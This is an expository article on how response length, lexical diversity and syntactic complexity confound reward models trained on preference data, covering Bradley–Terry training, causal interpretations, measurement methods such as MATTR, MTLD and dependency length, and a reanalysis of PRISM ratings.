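# Length, lexical diversity and syntactic complexity as confounds in reward modelling

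## Preference data, reward models and what counts as a confound

A reward model is a program, usually a language model with a new final layer, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for the response's quality. Developers train it on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to the same prompt and a label showing which one a person or another AI model preferred. They then use its scores to train the language models behind chatbots, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

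All of this depends on the scores following quality, but two responses to the same prompt also differ in other ways. One is nearly always longer. One may use a more varied vocabulary, which linguists call lexical diversity, or more involved sentences, which they call syntactic complexity. A program can compute these complexity features from the text alone, without judging the content. If the chosen responses in a dataset tend to score higher on one of these features, the reward model can learn to reward that feature instead of quality. Researchers have studied this far more for length than for vocabulary or sentence structure, so most of the arguments about it concern length.

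### From a choice to a score

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why leaves turn yellow in autumn and gets two answers, both invented for this example. The plain one:

Leaves are green because of chlorophyll. They also hold yellow pigments, which show when the chlorophyll breaks down in autumn.

The ornate one:

> As autumn's gentle chill descends upon the countryside, the chlorophyll that, throughout the long and radiant summer, lent every leaf its familiar green gradually breaks down, whereupon the golden pigments that had lingered unseen beneath it emerge at last in quiet splendour.

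The botany is the same. The ornate answer has 42 words to the plain one's 24, and 38 of those 42 are different words, against 17 of the 24. It is a single sentence in which "chlorophyll" stands fifteen words before its verb, while the plain answer has four sentences of six words each and never puts more than two words' distance between subject and verb. (Fair measurement takes more care than this, if only because a text's length affects how often its words repeat.)

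When a rater picks the more ornate of two answers, the dataset records the prompt, both texts and the winner, but usually not the reason. Even projects that collect reasons may not use them. For *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions by browsing the web, contractors could annotate the support for each claim and rate the answers on several points, but the training used only their final verdict. Contractors were instructed to credit additional helpful information and mark down irrelevant information when reaching that verdict. A longer answer could therefore win or lose because of its extra words, and the label would not show which of them affected the verdict.

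The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects such verdicts to scores. Write $r(x, A)$ for the score of answer $A$ to prompt $x$. Then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Training works backwards from the verdicts to the scores. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had raters compare summaries of Reddit posts and trained a reward model to minimise, on average over all the pairs, the loss

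$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

When the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 if the chosen answer leads by one point and rises to 1.31 if it trails by one, so training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other's. When raters judged two answers equally good, *WebGPT* set the target probability at 50%, so the loss for that pair is lowest when the scores are equal.

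Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) note in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that one could add any constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt and fit the data equally well.

The loss also has no term for the reason behind a choice, so any difference between the two texts can help to lower it. An extreme case is a reward model that responds only to which answer is longer. If the longer answer wins 60 pairs in every 100, the best fit scores it $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points higher, and the average loss drops from 0.693 to 0.673. This gain is small, but it is available on any prompt and requires no knowledge of the subject.

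### From a score to a trained model

In RLHF the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm (most often proximal policy optimization, or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more probable. Stiennon and colleagues maximised

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the start. The second term keeps the model varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model's scores mean something. Within that limit, anything that raises the score pays. If the reward model gives 0.41 points for being longer, the language model can collect them on every prompt.

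Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs, replacing the score in the Bradley–Terry loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_0)$. The language model can still learn a preference for length from the pairs, but there is no separate reward model to inspect for it.

Early studies of RLHF already found that outputs grew longer. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts whose human-written summaries ran to between 24 and 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), to limit the influence of length, but their trained models still learned to write longer summaries than the human ones. After they adjusted for length, raters' preference for the largest model's summaries over the human ones fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human feedback with AI feedback, summaries averaged 161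 characters after RLHF and 132 from the model without it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) count the question-answering work on *WebGPT* among the studies that noticed the growth, and write that such work "largely dismissed it as an artifact of PPO". That is harsh on Stiennon and colleagues, who measured the effect and tried to subtract it, but length was still treated as a side effect to remove until Singhal and colleagues made it their subject.

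### Three ways for length and preference to go together

A correlation between length and winning can come from at least three causal arrangements, and they call for different treatment.

**A shared cause.** Length can predict which answer a rater prefers without affecting the choice, if length and quality share a cause. Suppose more capable language models write better answers and also, for unrelated reasons, longer ones. In a causal diagram, arrows run from the model's ability to both quality and length, but only quality has an arrow to the rater's choice. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) gives the textbook parallel that countries that eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates, plausibly because national wealth raises both.

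*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates such a case, in which a hidden variable, user engagement, raises both the quality of the content and its length. The simulated preference depends only on quality, but the learned reward also increases with length, so padding an answer raises its score. This can happen whenever a reward model measures quality imperfectly, because length then carries information about the unmeasured part of quality.

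Real votes show traces of the same pattern. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Without controls for which model wrote each answer, an advantage of one standard deviation in mean sentence length was associated with 23.7% higher odds of winning. With those controls, the figure fell to 2.3% and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. For lexical diversity, it fell from 32.3% to 16.8%. Most of the apparent reward for long sentences therefore came from differences between models, but these need not all be differences in ability. Controlling for a model's identity removes the effect of everything stable about it, including its stylistic habits, so part of the drop may reflect a real response to style.

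When length and quality share a cause, the analysis should control for that cause, for example by comparing answers from the same model. Length should get no weight in the reward, even though it helps predict quality, because it isn't part of what makes an answer good.

Length can be a mediator, which is a variable through which a cause has part of its effect. Suppose a third answer about the leaves adds that some maples turn red because they make a new pigment in autumn. A reader who prefers this answer for being more complete is responding to information that took extra words to give. Completeness affects length, which in turn affects preference, so removing the effect of length also removes the effect of completeness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use completeness and length as an example of features that are hard to separate, since answers that are both complete and succinct are rare.

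A blanket correction for length does harm here. At most, the correction should stop rewarding words beyond what the content needs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) adopts this kind of target for school mathematics questions, whose answers can be lengthened without becoming wrong. It aims to remove the effect of length on reward when correctness is equal, and explicitly does not aim to remove it everywhere.

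Raters may also reward length for its own sake, perhaps because longer answers look like more effort or because they skim. Length then directly affects preference, and padding the plain answer would be enough to change the rater's mind. Kim and colleagues similarly define length bias as a tendency to score longer responses higher even when they are no more informative.

When raters favor longer responses, a reward model that scores them higher is predicting the raters' preferences correctly, and the fault is in the labels. Removing the influence of length is right, but it will lower the model's agreement with its raters, which would be a sign of failure in most other settings.

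All of these arrangements can occur in one dataset, and it can be hard to tell which of them explains even a single finding. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people who rated chatbot responses and then judged the response they had chosen on several qualities. The longer the chosen response was relative to its rivals, the more factual and informative they judged it, though the association was small (0.09 in standardised units). The longer responses may have contained more information, or readers may have inferred that they did from their length, which would mean that readers preferred length but experienced the preference as a judgement of content.

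### One vocabulary for different problems

Researchers call all of these "confounding" or "bias", often without saying which they mean. Strictly, a confounder influences both the thing under study and the outcome, which distorts the apparent link between them. If abler models write longer answers and we are studying how length affects preference, the confounder is ability, not length. Length is then a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the choice in the training data without being a reason for it. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar keep to this usage and give length as an example of a spurious feature. Their confounder is a characteristic of the user. For example, medical experts ask specialised questions, which draw long and technical answers, and they also like such answers more than other people do.

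Others use the term more loosely. Stiennon and colleagues call summary length a "confounding factor" but grant in the same passage that the right length is implicitly part of the task, which sounds more like mediation. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a paper on an automatic benchmark for chatbots, call length a "confounder", a "spurious correlate" and a "mediator" within a few pages. Their diagram shows length as a mediator. The choice of model affects the length of the answer, which affects the automatic judge's preference, and they use a regression to remove that path because they consider it undesirable.

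Calling length a mediator doesn't settle whether to correct for it. In a causal diagram, the path from completeness through length to preference has the same shape as the path from a model's wordy habits through length to preference, but most people would want to keep the first and remove the second. That choice depends on a judgement about what makes a good answer, which can be recorded in the diagram but not derived from it.

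### What a statistical control cannot separate

If the longer answer wins 60 pairs in 100, as in the earlier dataset, and the gap in length is the same in every pair, a regression of the choices on length gives a coefficient of 0.41. It does so whether the longer answers won because more capable models wrote them, because they contained more, or because the raters liked length itself. Setting the length difference to zero gives a predicted win rate of 50% in all three cases. This removes a bias if the raters liked length itself, but otherwise it removes credit that the longer answers had earned. Because the output is identical, it cannot be used to distinguish wasted words from useful ones, and every method of measuring or correcting for complexity features has this problem.

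Adding a measure of quality to the regression helps only to the extent that the measure is good and the data contain enough answers that are long but poor or short but good. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect of the second condition using two other features, truthfulness and instruction-following. They took responses scored on both, computed preferences from a fixed formula that weighted the two scores, and varied how strongly the features were correlated in the training data. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the two features favoured different responses fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. A reward model can therefore weight correlated features wrongly and still be nearly as accurate on data that resemble its training set.

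A loss of accuracy after a correction does not show that the correction went wrong either. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Bu and colleagues from 2025 on two ways of weakening the link between reward and length. Both lowered overall agreement with human preferences and more than doubled the failures on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. If those annotators wanted the content, the methods over-corrected by removing real differences in quality along with the bias. But some of these failures are what a successful correction would produce if the annotators merely liked length.

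Zilinskas and colleagues face the same problem with their votes, which fit two explanations. Presentation may sway users regardless of content, or stronger models may present their answers better as part of answering better. They conclude that separating the two takes an experiment that varies presentation while holding content fixed. Such an experiment is easy to imagine for length, since one can pad or trim an answer. It is much harder to change an answer's vocabulary or syntax without changing its meaning, tone or length.

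## Measuring length, lexical diversity and syntactic complexity

Researchers need to measure a complexity feature before they can vary it or control for it, and each feature has several possible measures. Most measures of vocabulary and sentence structure also change with the length of the text, so a careless choice can make an effect of length look like an effect of vocabulary.

### Length

Word counts are the easiest to interpret, though programs treat hyphens and contractions differently, and some languages put no spaces between words. Character counts avoid these problems but depend on word length, so replacing "use" with "utilise" raises the count without adding a word. Token counts depend on the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Each model family has its own, so counts from different tokenizers are not directly comparable. Rare or technical words often break into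 several tokens, so even a single tokenizer's count reflects vocabulary as well as length.

For ordinary prose in one language, the unit usually matters less than the way of comparing the two lengths in a pair:

| Words in the two responses | Difference | Log ratio | Difference divided by sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | 50 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| 550 and 500 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 and 500 | 500 | 0.69 | 0.33 |

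The raw difference assumes no diminishing returns. In a Bradley–Terry regression with coefficient $b$, fifty extra words multiply the odds of winning by $e^{50b}$, whether the rival answer has 50 words or 500. The log ratio assumes that equal proportions matter equally, because the odds become

$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \left(\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)^{b},$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the two lengths and everything else is equal. If $b$ is 0.5, each doubling multiplies the odds by 1.41, but the second doubling takes twice as many words as the first. Dividing the difference by the sum gives about half the log ratio when the lengths are close. It can never exceed 1, so it builds in a ceiling: an answer ten times as long as its rival gets 0.82, and one a hundred times as long gets only 0.98.

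Published studies differ in how they measure length. *PRISM-X* (2026), on chatbots fine-tuned to individual users, enters length in hundreds of characters, which assumes that every additional hundred has the same effect. Zilinskas and colleagues standardise the raw difference in tokens, whereas earlier work they cite standardised a relative difference. Standardising changes only the unit, so using the raw difference still assumes that every additional token has the same effect.

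A raw length gap is also hard to interpret without the lengths themselves. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of written and spoken responses, drew a quarter of its pairs from those with the largest gaps, at least 449 characters, or roughly 75 English words. The responses came from PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations in which Chen and colleagues found a median length of 57 words, so the gap is longer than a typical response. The same gap between two long essays would be a small fraction of their length.

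Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *PSI-Bench*, chose a log scale for this reason. They compared AI simulations of patients with depression against human conversations, and the simulations were wordier by large factors. Their similarity score is

$$100 \cdot \exp\left(-\left|\log \frac{c_{\text{simulated}}}{c_{\text{human}}}\right|\right),$$

where $c$ is an average word count. This is just the smaller average divided by the larger, times 100. A simulator that writes twice as much as a person scores 50, and so does one that writes half as much. A study of preferences has to keep the sign, since it matters which response was longer.

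If these versions are entered with a single coefficient, none of them can capture a preference for longer answers that reverses when an answer gets too long. A simple check is to sort the pairs into bands by log ratio and plot how often the longer answer wins in each band. If the curve rises and then falls, a single coefficient will misrepresent it.

### Lexical diversity

The type-token ratio (TTR) is the number of different words divided by the number of words. Take this invented sentence:

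> The leaf was green and the stem was green, but the flower was red and the fruit was brown.

It has 19 words, 11 of them different, so its TTR is 0.58.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) applies the same division within a fixed-size window, moves the window along one word at a time and averages the results. With a window of ten words, the sentence has ten windows. The first four contain seven different words each and the other six contain eight, which gives a MATTR of 0.76. Windows are longer in practice. Zilinskas and colleagues used 50 tokens, while *Three Buddhist Vocabularies* (2026), a study of translated scripture, used 500, which is more than many chatbot responses contain. Longer windows contain more repetition and give lower values, so two MATTR figures are comparable only if they use the same window size.

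The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words before the type-token ratio (TTR) falls to 0.72. *Reviews Matter* (2018), a study of fan fiction, describes the procedure. A program reads the text word by word and keeps a running TTR. When the ratio reaches 0.72 or less, it counts one "factor" and starts again with the next word. Any leftover words count as a fraction of a factor, from 0 if none of them repeats to nearly 1 if their TTR is just above 0.72. MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of factors.

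In the example, the running TTR falls to 0.67 at the second "green", which completes a factor after nine words. The remaining ten words include eight different ones, a TTR of 0.80, so they count as $(1-0.80)/(1-0.72) = 0.71$ of a factor. The result is $19/1.71 = 11.1$. Programs usually repeat the count from the last word to the first and average the two results. Counted backwards, the sentence yields exactly one factor and a value of 19, so its MTLD is about 15. MTLD can be unreliable for short texts, as the difference between 11 and 19 for the same words shows.

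#### Why TTR misleads

A 100-word passage with 70 different words has a TTR of 0.70. Repeating the passage halves its TTR to 0.35, because the text now has 200 words but still only 70 different ones. MATTR with a 50-word window hardly changes. Of the doubled passage's 151 windows, 102 are the original 51, each appearing twice. The other 49 span the join and combine the end of the passage with its beginning.

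Ordinary texts show a milder version of this. Words like "the" and "of" recur, while new words become rarer as a text goes on, so the longer response in a preference pair will usually have the lower TTR. If longer responses tend to win, raters will seem to dislike varied vocabulary even if they pay no attention to it.

*A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) found a correlation of 0.15 between the type-token ratio (TTR) of 2,000 prompts and human ratings of how helpful the responses were. It warns that prompt length confounds this result and finds no evidence that diverse wording improves responses. Distinct-n, a popular score in AI research, counts different word sequences instead of different words. *User Simulation with Large Language Models for Evaluating Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2023) points out that distinct-n is essentially TTR for sequences, so it probably depends on length too.

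The doubled passage also exposes a weakness in MATTR. Repeating a text word for word makes it more repetitive but barely changes its MATTR, because no window is wide enough to capture the repetition.

#### How short is too short

MTLD depends much less on length than TTR does, but only in texts that are long enough. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) cites evidence from learners' speech that MTLD resists length effects in texts of at least about 100 tokens, but sets its minimum at 30 because some of its texts were so short. *Reviews Matter* required 100 words. Chen and colleagues used MTLD as a feature and removed only responses of fewer than three words, so at least half of their values come from texts well under 100 words.

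The ornate answer about autumn leaves shows how MTLD can go wrong on short texts. It has 42 words, 38 of them different, and its TTR stays well above 0.72, so the whole text counts as about a third of a factor. This gives an MTLD of 123, nearly three times the number of words in the answer. If one more of the 42 words were a repeat, MTLD would drop to 99. Averaging over thousands of responses reduces this noise, but it can't remove a bias that all the short texts share.

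*SlopBench* (Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of models with people, compared emails, essays, social posts and workplace chat written by 18 models with human texts from before ChatGPT. Every model had a higher average MTLD than the human texts in every domain. The minimum text length was only 20 tokens, and the gap was widest where the human texts were shortest, so some of it may come from length. Email is the fairest comparison because the lengths were similar. The human emails had an average MTLD of 101.5, and the models' averages ranged from 107.3 to 149.8.

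Roongta and colleagues had considered low diversity as a sign of formulaic writing but dropped it because the results went in the opposite direction from the one expected. The models did repeat themselves, but across answers rather than within them. Each model answered each task up to ten times, and the benchmark measured how often its answers opened with the same five words, on a scale from 0 (no repeats) to 100 (always the same). Mistral Large had a mid-range MTLD but scored 91.2 on repeated openers, meaning that roughly nine in ten of its answers to a task began identically. Removing greetings and headings lowered the score only to 90.0. TTR, MATTR and MTLD are each calculated on one text at a time, so they can't detect this repetition. A study of how a reward model affects a language model's style should therefore also compare several responses to the same prompt.

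Even a lexical diversity measure that is little affected by text length can relate differently to the outcome in short and long texts. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), users in conversations about finance were less likely to have to repeat their request after short responses with a higher MTLD than after short responses with a lower one. This difference shrank as responses grew longer and disappeared at around 600 words. MTLD and length also interacted in conversations about health. An analysis of lexical diversity should therefore include length as a separate variable and test whether the two interact.

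All of these measures quantify variety rather than difficulty. A text can have a high MTLD with only everyday words, and a text full of rare terms can have a low one if it repeats them often. *Is Trump's Vocabulary Poor?* (2026) criticises the literature for not clearly separating diversity from richness, sophistication and density.

### Syntactic complexity

Mean sentence length is the number of words divided by the number of sentences. It can be computed without grammatical analysis, but it doesn't distinguish sentences that are long because they list many nouns from sentences that are long because they contain many subordinate clauses.

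Other measures start from a dependency parse, in which a program links each word to the word it grammatically depends on, called its head. The main verb hangs from an artificial root. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, illustrate their measures with the German sentence "Es gibt drei Runden" ("There are three rounds"):

| Word | Position | Head | Distance |
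|---|---|---|---|
| Es | 1 | gibt | 1 |
| gibt | 2 | root (position 0) | 2 |
| drei | 3 | Runden | 1 |
| Runden | 4 | gibt | 2 |

Maximal tree depth is the number of links on the longest path down from the root. Here the path runs from the root through "gibt" and "Runden" to "drei", so the depth is 3. Average dependency length is the mean of the distances, $6/4 = 1.5$. For the share of complex structures, Wang and colleagues take the proportion of links that span more than three words, which is zero in this sentence. They also combine depth with sentence length:

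$$SC = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{words}}{\text{heads}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\text{depth} = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{4}{3} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 3 = 2.17.$$

The average of 1.5 includes the link to the root. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (Clark, Martin and Mahowald, 2026) leaves that link out, which would lower the average here to 1.33. "Parse depth" can also mean the depth of a constituency tree, which nests phrases inside larger phrases, as in *Domain Regeneration* (Ju, Blix and Williams, 2025).

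Wang and colleagues tested their measures on German sentences paired with simplified versions. Depth, average dependency length and the combined score were consistently lower for the simplified sentences, but the share of long links was not. They also found only weak correlations between several of the measures, especially between depth and the share of long links, and concluded that all four are necessary. But the weak correlations may instead mean that one measure is mostly noise. The share of long links is the most likely one, because it ignores changes in link length that don't cross the three-word threshold, and short sentences have few links.

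A sentence with a lower average dependency length isn't necessarily easier to read. In "the book that the professor wrote", the average is 2.0. Dropping "that" lowers it to 1.5, because this removes the three-word link between "that" and "wrote" and shortens the link between "book" and "wrote". But Clark and colleagues count such clauses without "that" among the features associated with difficult reading.

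#### Separating dependency length from sentence length

A link in a sentence of $n$ words can span at most $n-1$ words. If the words were in random order, the average link would span $(n+1)/3$ words, which is 2 for a five-word sentence and 7 for a twenty-word one. People tend to keep related words close together, so the real increase is smaller, but longer sentences still have longer links on average. A model that only writes longer sentences will therefore appear to use more complex syntax.

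Clark and colleagues remove this effect with direct standardisation, a method that epidemiologists use to compare death rates in populations of different ages. They sort sentences into bins of 1–5, 6–10, 11–15, 16–20 and 21–30 words and compute the mean dependency length in each bin for each source. For every source, they then average the bin means, weighting each bin by its share of the dependency links in Wikipedia.

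Suppose two models both average 1.8 in short sentences and 2.6 in long ones, but the first has 80% of its links in short sentences and the second has only 20%. Their raw averages are 1.96 and 2.44, even though they have the same average within each length bin. Weighting the two bins equally gives both models an average of 2.2.

After this adjustment, conversational text from most of the nine leading models that Clark and colleagues tested still had longer dependencies than the human comparison text, which came from film and television subtitles. Scripted dialogue differs in genre from a chatbot's explanations, which may account for part of the gap.

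The method has two drawbacks for preference data. Clark and colleagues drop sentences of more than 30 words, which would remove the ornate answer about leaves entirely, and a single response rarely has enough sentences to fill five bins. A more practical approach for preference pairs is to take each sentence's average dependency length, subtract the mean for sentences of the same length across the whole dataset, and average the differences over the response. Averaging is safer than using only the most complex sentence's score, because a response with more sentences is more likely to contain an extreme one.

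### Readability formulas

Readability formulas promise a single number for difficulty. The Flesch–Kincaid formula estimates the American school grade needed to follow a text:

$$0.39 \cdot \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \cdot \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59.$$

Splitting a 30-word sentence into two of 15 words lowers the Flesch–Kincaid grade by nearly six, even if the words stay the same. The formula uses only sentence length and word length. Adding it to a regression that already includes both therefore adds no information and makes the coefficients impossible to estimate separately. The Coleman–Liau formula works on the same principle but measures word length in letters instead of syllables. Zilinskas and colleagues used both formulas for their French votes, along with the Kandel–Moles formula, which is calibrated for French.

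The formulas' scores also depend on the software used. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) counted syllables with a pronouncing dictionary because programs that rely on hyphenation points undercount them, and warns that scores from the two methods aren't comparable. Ju and colleagues computed Flesch–Kincaid only for articles of more than 100 words because they considered scores for shorter ones unreliable.

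### Preparing the text

Chatbot responses contain a lot of text that isn't written in sentences, such as lists, tables and code. If a program ignores line breaks, a recipe that lists "Buy flour", "Preheat the oven" and "Grease the tin" without full stops becomes one sentence of eight words, and the parser will assign grammatical links between steps that have none. Clark and colleagues remove blocks of code and treat headings, list items, table cells and paragraph breaks as sentence boundaries. They replace each web address, file path or piece of code within a sentence with a single placeholder word, which keeps the rest of the sentence intact. They apply the same extraction to the human texts that they compare with chat and coding.

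Ju and colleagues drop sentences with fewer than three words or more than 500, and any without a verb. That suits encyclopedia articles, but in a preference dataset it could delete most of a bulleted answer while leaving the other answer, written in full paragraphs, untouched. Researchers who use such a filter should record how much text it removes from each answer in a pair. They should also record parser failures for each answer, because the parser is most likely to fail on unusual or deeply nested sentences.

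Technical terms and names raise lexical diversity, since each adds a new word. An answer that names ten medicines will score higher than one that says "some medicines" because of this difference in content. Comparing responses to the same prompt helps, because they are about the same subject. Chen and colleagues do this by subtracting each feature's average across a conversation's responses. Such comparisons don't help when one response is simply more specific. Researchers must also decide whether to reduce words to their dictionary forms. If they don't, "leaf" and "leaves" count as different words, which matters more in languages with many endings, such as French.

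Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the rater usually doesn't see it. Clark and colleagues cut such reasoning from the start of three essays by Kimi K2.5. Token counts can include reasoning even when the saved text does not. In Clark and colleagues' chat experiment, seven of the ten conversations with Olmo Think reached the output token limit early because the model's reasoning counted towards it. Using such a count as response length would treat raters as reacting to text they never read.

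Word lists can measure topic instead of style. Zheng studied how the wording of 32,638 abstracts submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, related to reviewers' scores. An early result suggested that reviewers penalised promotional language, but 71.8% of the "hype" list was standard vocabulary in the field. When Zheng kept only the genuinely promotional words, the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. A list of words thought to be typical of language models had the same problem, with 75.4% ordinary vocabulary, and Zheng withdrew both findings. A search pattern meant to find numerical results also mostly matched model names, such as GPT-4o.

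Zheng now prints the twenty most frequent matches of any word list or search pattern, in context, before using it. The study also splits words of three or more syllables into those in a lexicon of the field and those outside it, and treats only the second group as style. Topic varies less within a preference pair than between conference papers, but the same check takes minutes and would catch a list that scores the more technical answer higher.

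### A minimal set

Four measures cover most needs:

| Measure | How to compare a pair | Which responses |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the visible answer | Log ratio | All |
| MATTR, 50-word window | Difference | Both have at least 50 words |
| Mean sentence length | Log ratio | Both contain full sentences |
| Average dependency length, relative to sentences of equal length | Difference | Both contain sentences that parse |

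Word count should include everything the rater saw, including lists and code, but the other measures should use the cleaned prose. The log ratio is a sensible default for comparing length because responses in one dataset can range from a sentence to several pages, but the raw difference is worth running as a check. If a conclusion holds under only one of them, it depends on an assumption about whether each extra word matters less in a longer response, which the data may not settle.

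MATTR is a better first choice than MTLD for chatbot responses because it can handle shorter ones. With a 50-word window, the MATTR of a 50-word response is its ordinary TTR, which is noisy but comparable with that of any other 50-word sample. For shorter responses, some programs return ordinary TTR without warning, which makes the scores depend on length again. MTLD is a useful second measure when both responses in a pair have at least 100 words. Excluding short responses changes the sample, so the length analysis should still include all pairs, and the study should report how many pairs the diversity analysis excluded.

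Mean sentence length is easy to compute and to check by hand. Dependency length is worth parsing for only if it is adjusted for sentence length, since otherwise it largely repeats that measure. Readability formulas can be left out for the same reason. Tree depth, with the same adjustment, is a reasonable addition for a study mainly about syntax, but each overlapping measure added makes the separate effects harder to estimate.

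## What people's choices reward

An audit of human preference data compares the measured features of responses with the choices people made. The comparison works best among responses to the same prompt, rated by the same person. Suppose a generous rater asks for an essay, gets answers of 300 and 200 words, and scores them 80 and 90. A stricter rater asks for the capital of Peru, gets answers of 40 and 20 words, and scores them 40 and 50. Both raters preferred the shorter answer, but length and score correlate at 0.86 across all four answers.

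### Comparing answers to one prompt

Many published audits pool responses across prompts. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues, 2024) compared the average chosen response with the average rejected one in four datasets to find simple rules for labelling new preference pairs. Chosen responses were longer, scored as harder to read and had a lower type-token ratio (TTR). When each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, pooling doesn't change the difference between the averages. But the paper's statistical test treats the two groups as unrelated, so the large differences between prompts count as noise. The paper also tested each feature separately, so the result for TTR may only reflect length.

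Chen and colleagues avoided these problems in their reanalysis of PRISM, published in October 2026. In each PRISM conversation, a participant wrote an opening prompt, up to four of 21 language models answered it, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 29,347 answers in 7,978 conversations with 1,396 people. Within a conversation, its model for the rating $s_A$ of answer $A$ is

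$$s_A = \alpha + \mu_A + \pi_A + \sum_k \beta_k x_{kA} + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\alpha$ absorbs everything that the answers in a conversation share, including the prompt and the rater's generosity. The term $\mu$ does the same for the model that wrote the answer, and $\pi$ for its position on the screen. Each $x$ is a text feature and each $\beta$ its weight. Subtracting the equation for answer $B$ from the one for answer $A$ removes $\alpha$:

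$$s_A - s_B = (\mu_A - \mu_B) + (\pi_A - \pi_B) + \sum_k \beta_k (x_{kA} - x_{kB}) + \text{noise}.$$

If a dataset records only the winner, the same differences can go into a Bradley–Terry regression. Either way, the standard errors should allow for similarity among one person's ratings. Chen and colleagues did this by clustering the standard errors by participant.

### Length in the PRISM ratings

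Chen and colleagues computed twelve features. They designed seven to match qualities, such as creativity and factuality, that participants had rated for importance in an earlier survey. The survey did not ask about the other five, which include length. The weights below are in rating points per standard deviation, measured among answers to the same prompt and with the other features held constant.

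| Feature | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Lists and headings | Number of formatted lines | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-offs, repetition and invented dialogue | 1.58 |
| Similarity to the rater | Similarity in meaning to the rater's self-description | 0.83 |
| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | 0.65 |
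| Positive sentiment | Score from a word-based program | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" | 0.09 |
| Caution markers | Warnings and advice to seek help | 0.05 |
| Lexical diversity | MTLD | −0.07 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | −0.51 |
| Refusal language | Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | −2.14 |

Length has the largest weight, with a standard error of 0.31, but its effect is moderate. One standard deviation of length corresponded to about a tenth of the 52-point gap between the best and worst answers in a typical conversation. Model identity and answer position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within conversations, and adding all twelve features raised this to 25.6%.

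In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model. Length still mattered, but its weight was only 1.84 points, so the first-turn figure may include some differences between models that $\mu$ does not capture. That term adjusts for a model's average quality, so if a model does unusually well on certain prompts and also writes more in response to them, part of its advantage is attributed to length. The weight may also be lower in later turns because they differ from opening turns in other ways, or because two samples from one model are more alike.

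The weight also depended on the request. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics and 0.96 points higher in conversations about the participant's values than in unguided conversations that opened with a prompt of average length. Each additional standard deviation of prompt length added 1.38 points.

People also differed in how much they rewarded length. Chen and colleagues searched participants' written feedback for requests for shorter or longer answers. They scored each person by the share of conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones, leaving out the conversation under analysis. An increase of one standard deviation in this score lowered the weight on length by 0.78 points. Moving from 0 (no requests, or equally many of each) to 1 (a request for shorter answers every time) lowered it by 6.16 points, enough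 to cancel the average preference for length, though this figure is an extrapolation because few people can be near 1. The result held when the score used only earlier conversations, so people who had already asked for shorter answers went on to reward length less.

These scores are rough. An independent coder checked a sample and found that about a quarter of the requests flagged by the search rules were false alarms, and that the rules had missed about four-fifths of the requests the coder identified. On a scale adjusted for how widely each person spreads their ratings, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about one person in eleven prefers the shorter answer when the other features are equal. But a median of six conversations per person is too few to identify these people, and weights estimated from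 two halves of a person's conversations were almost uncorrelated.

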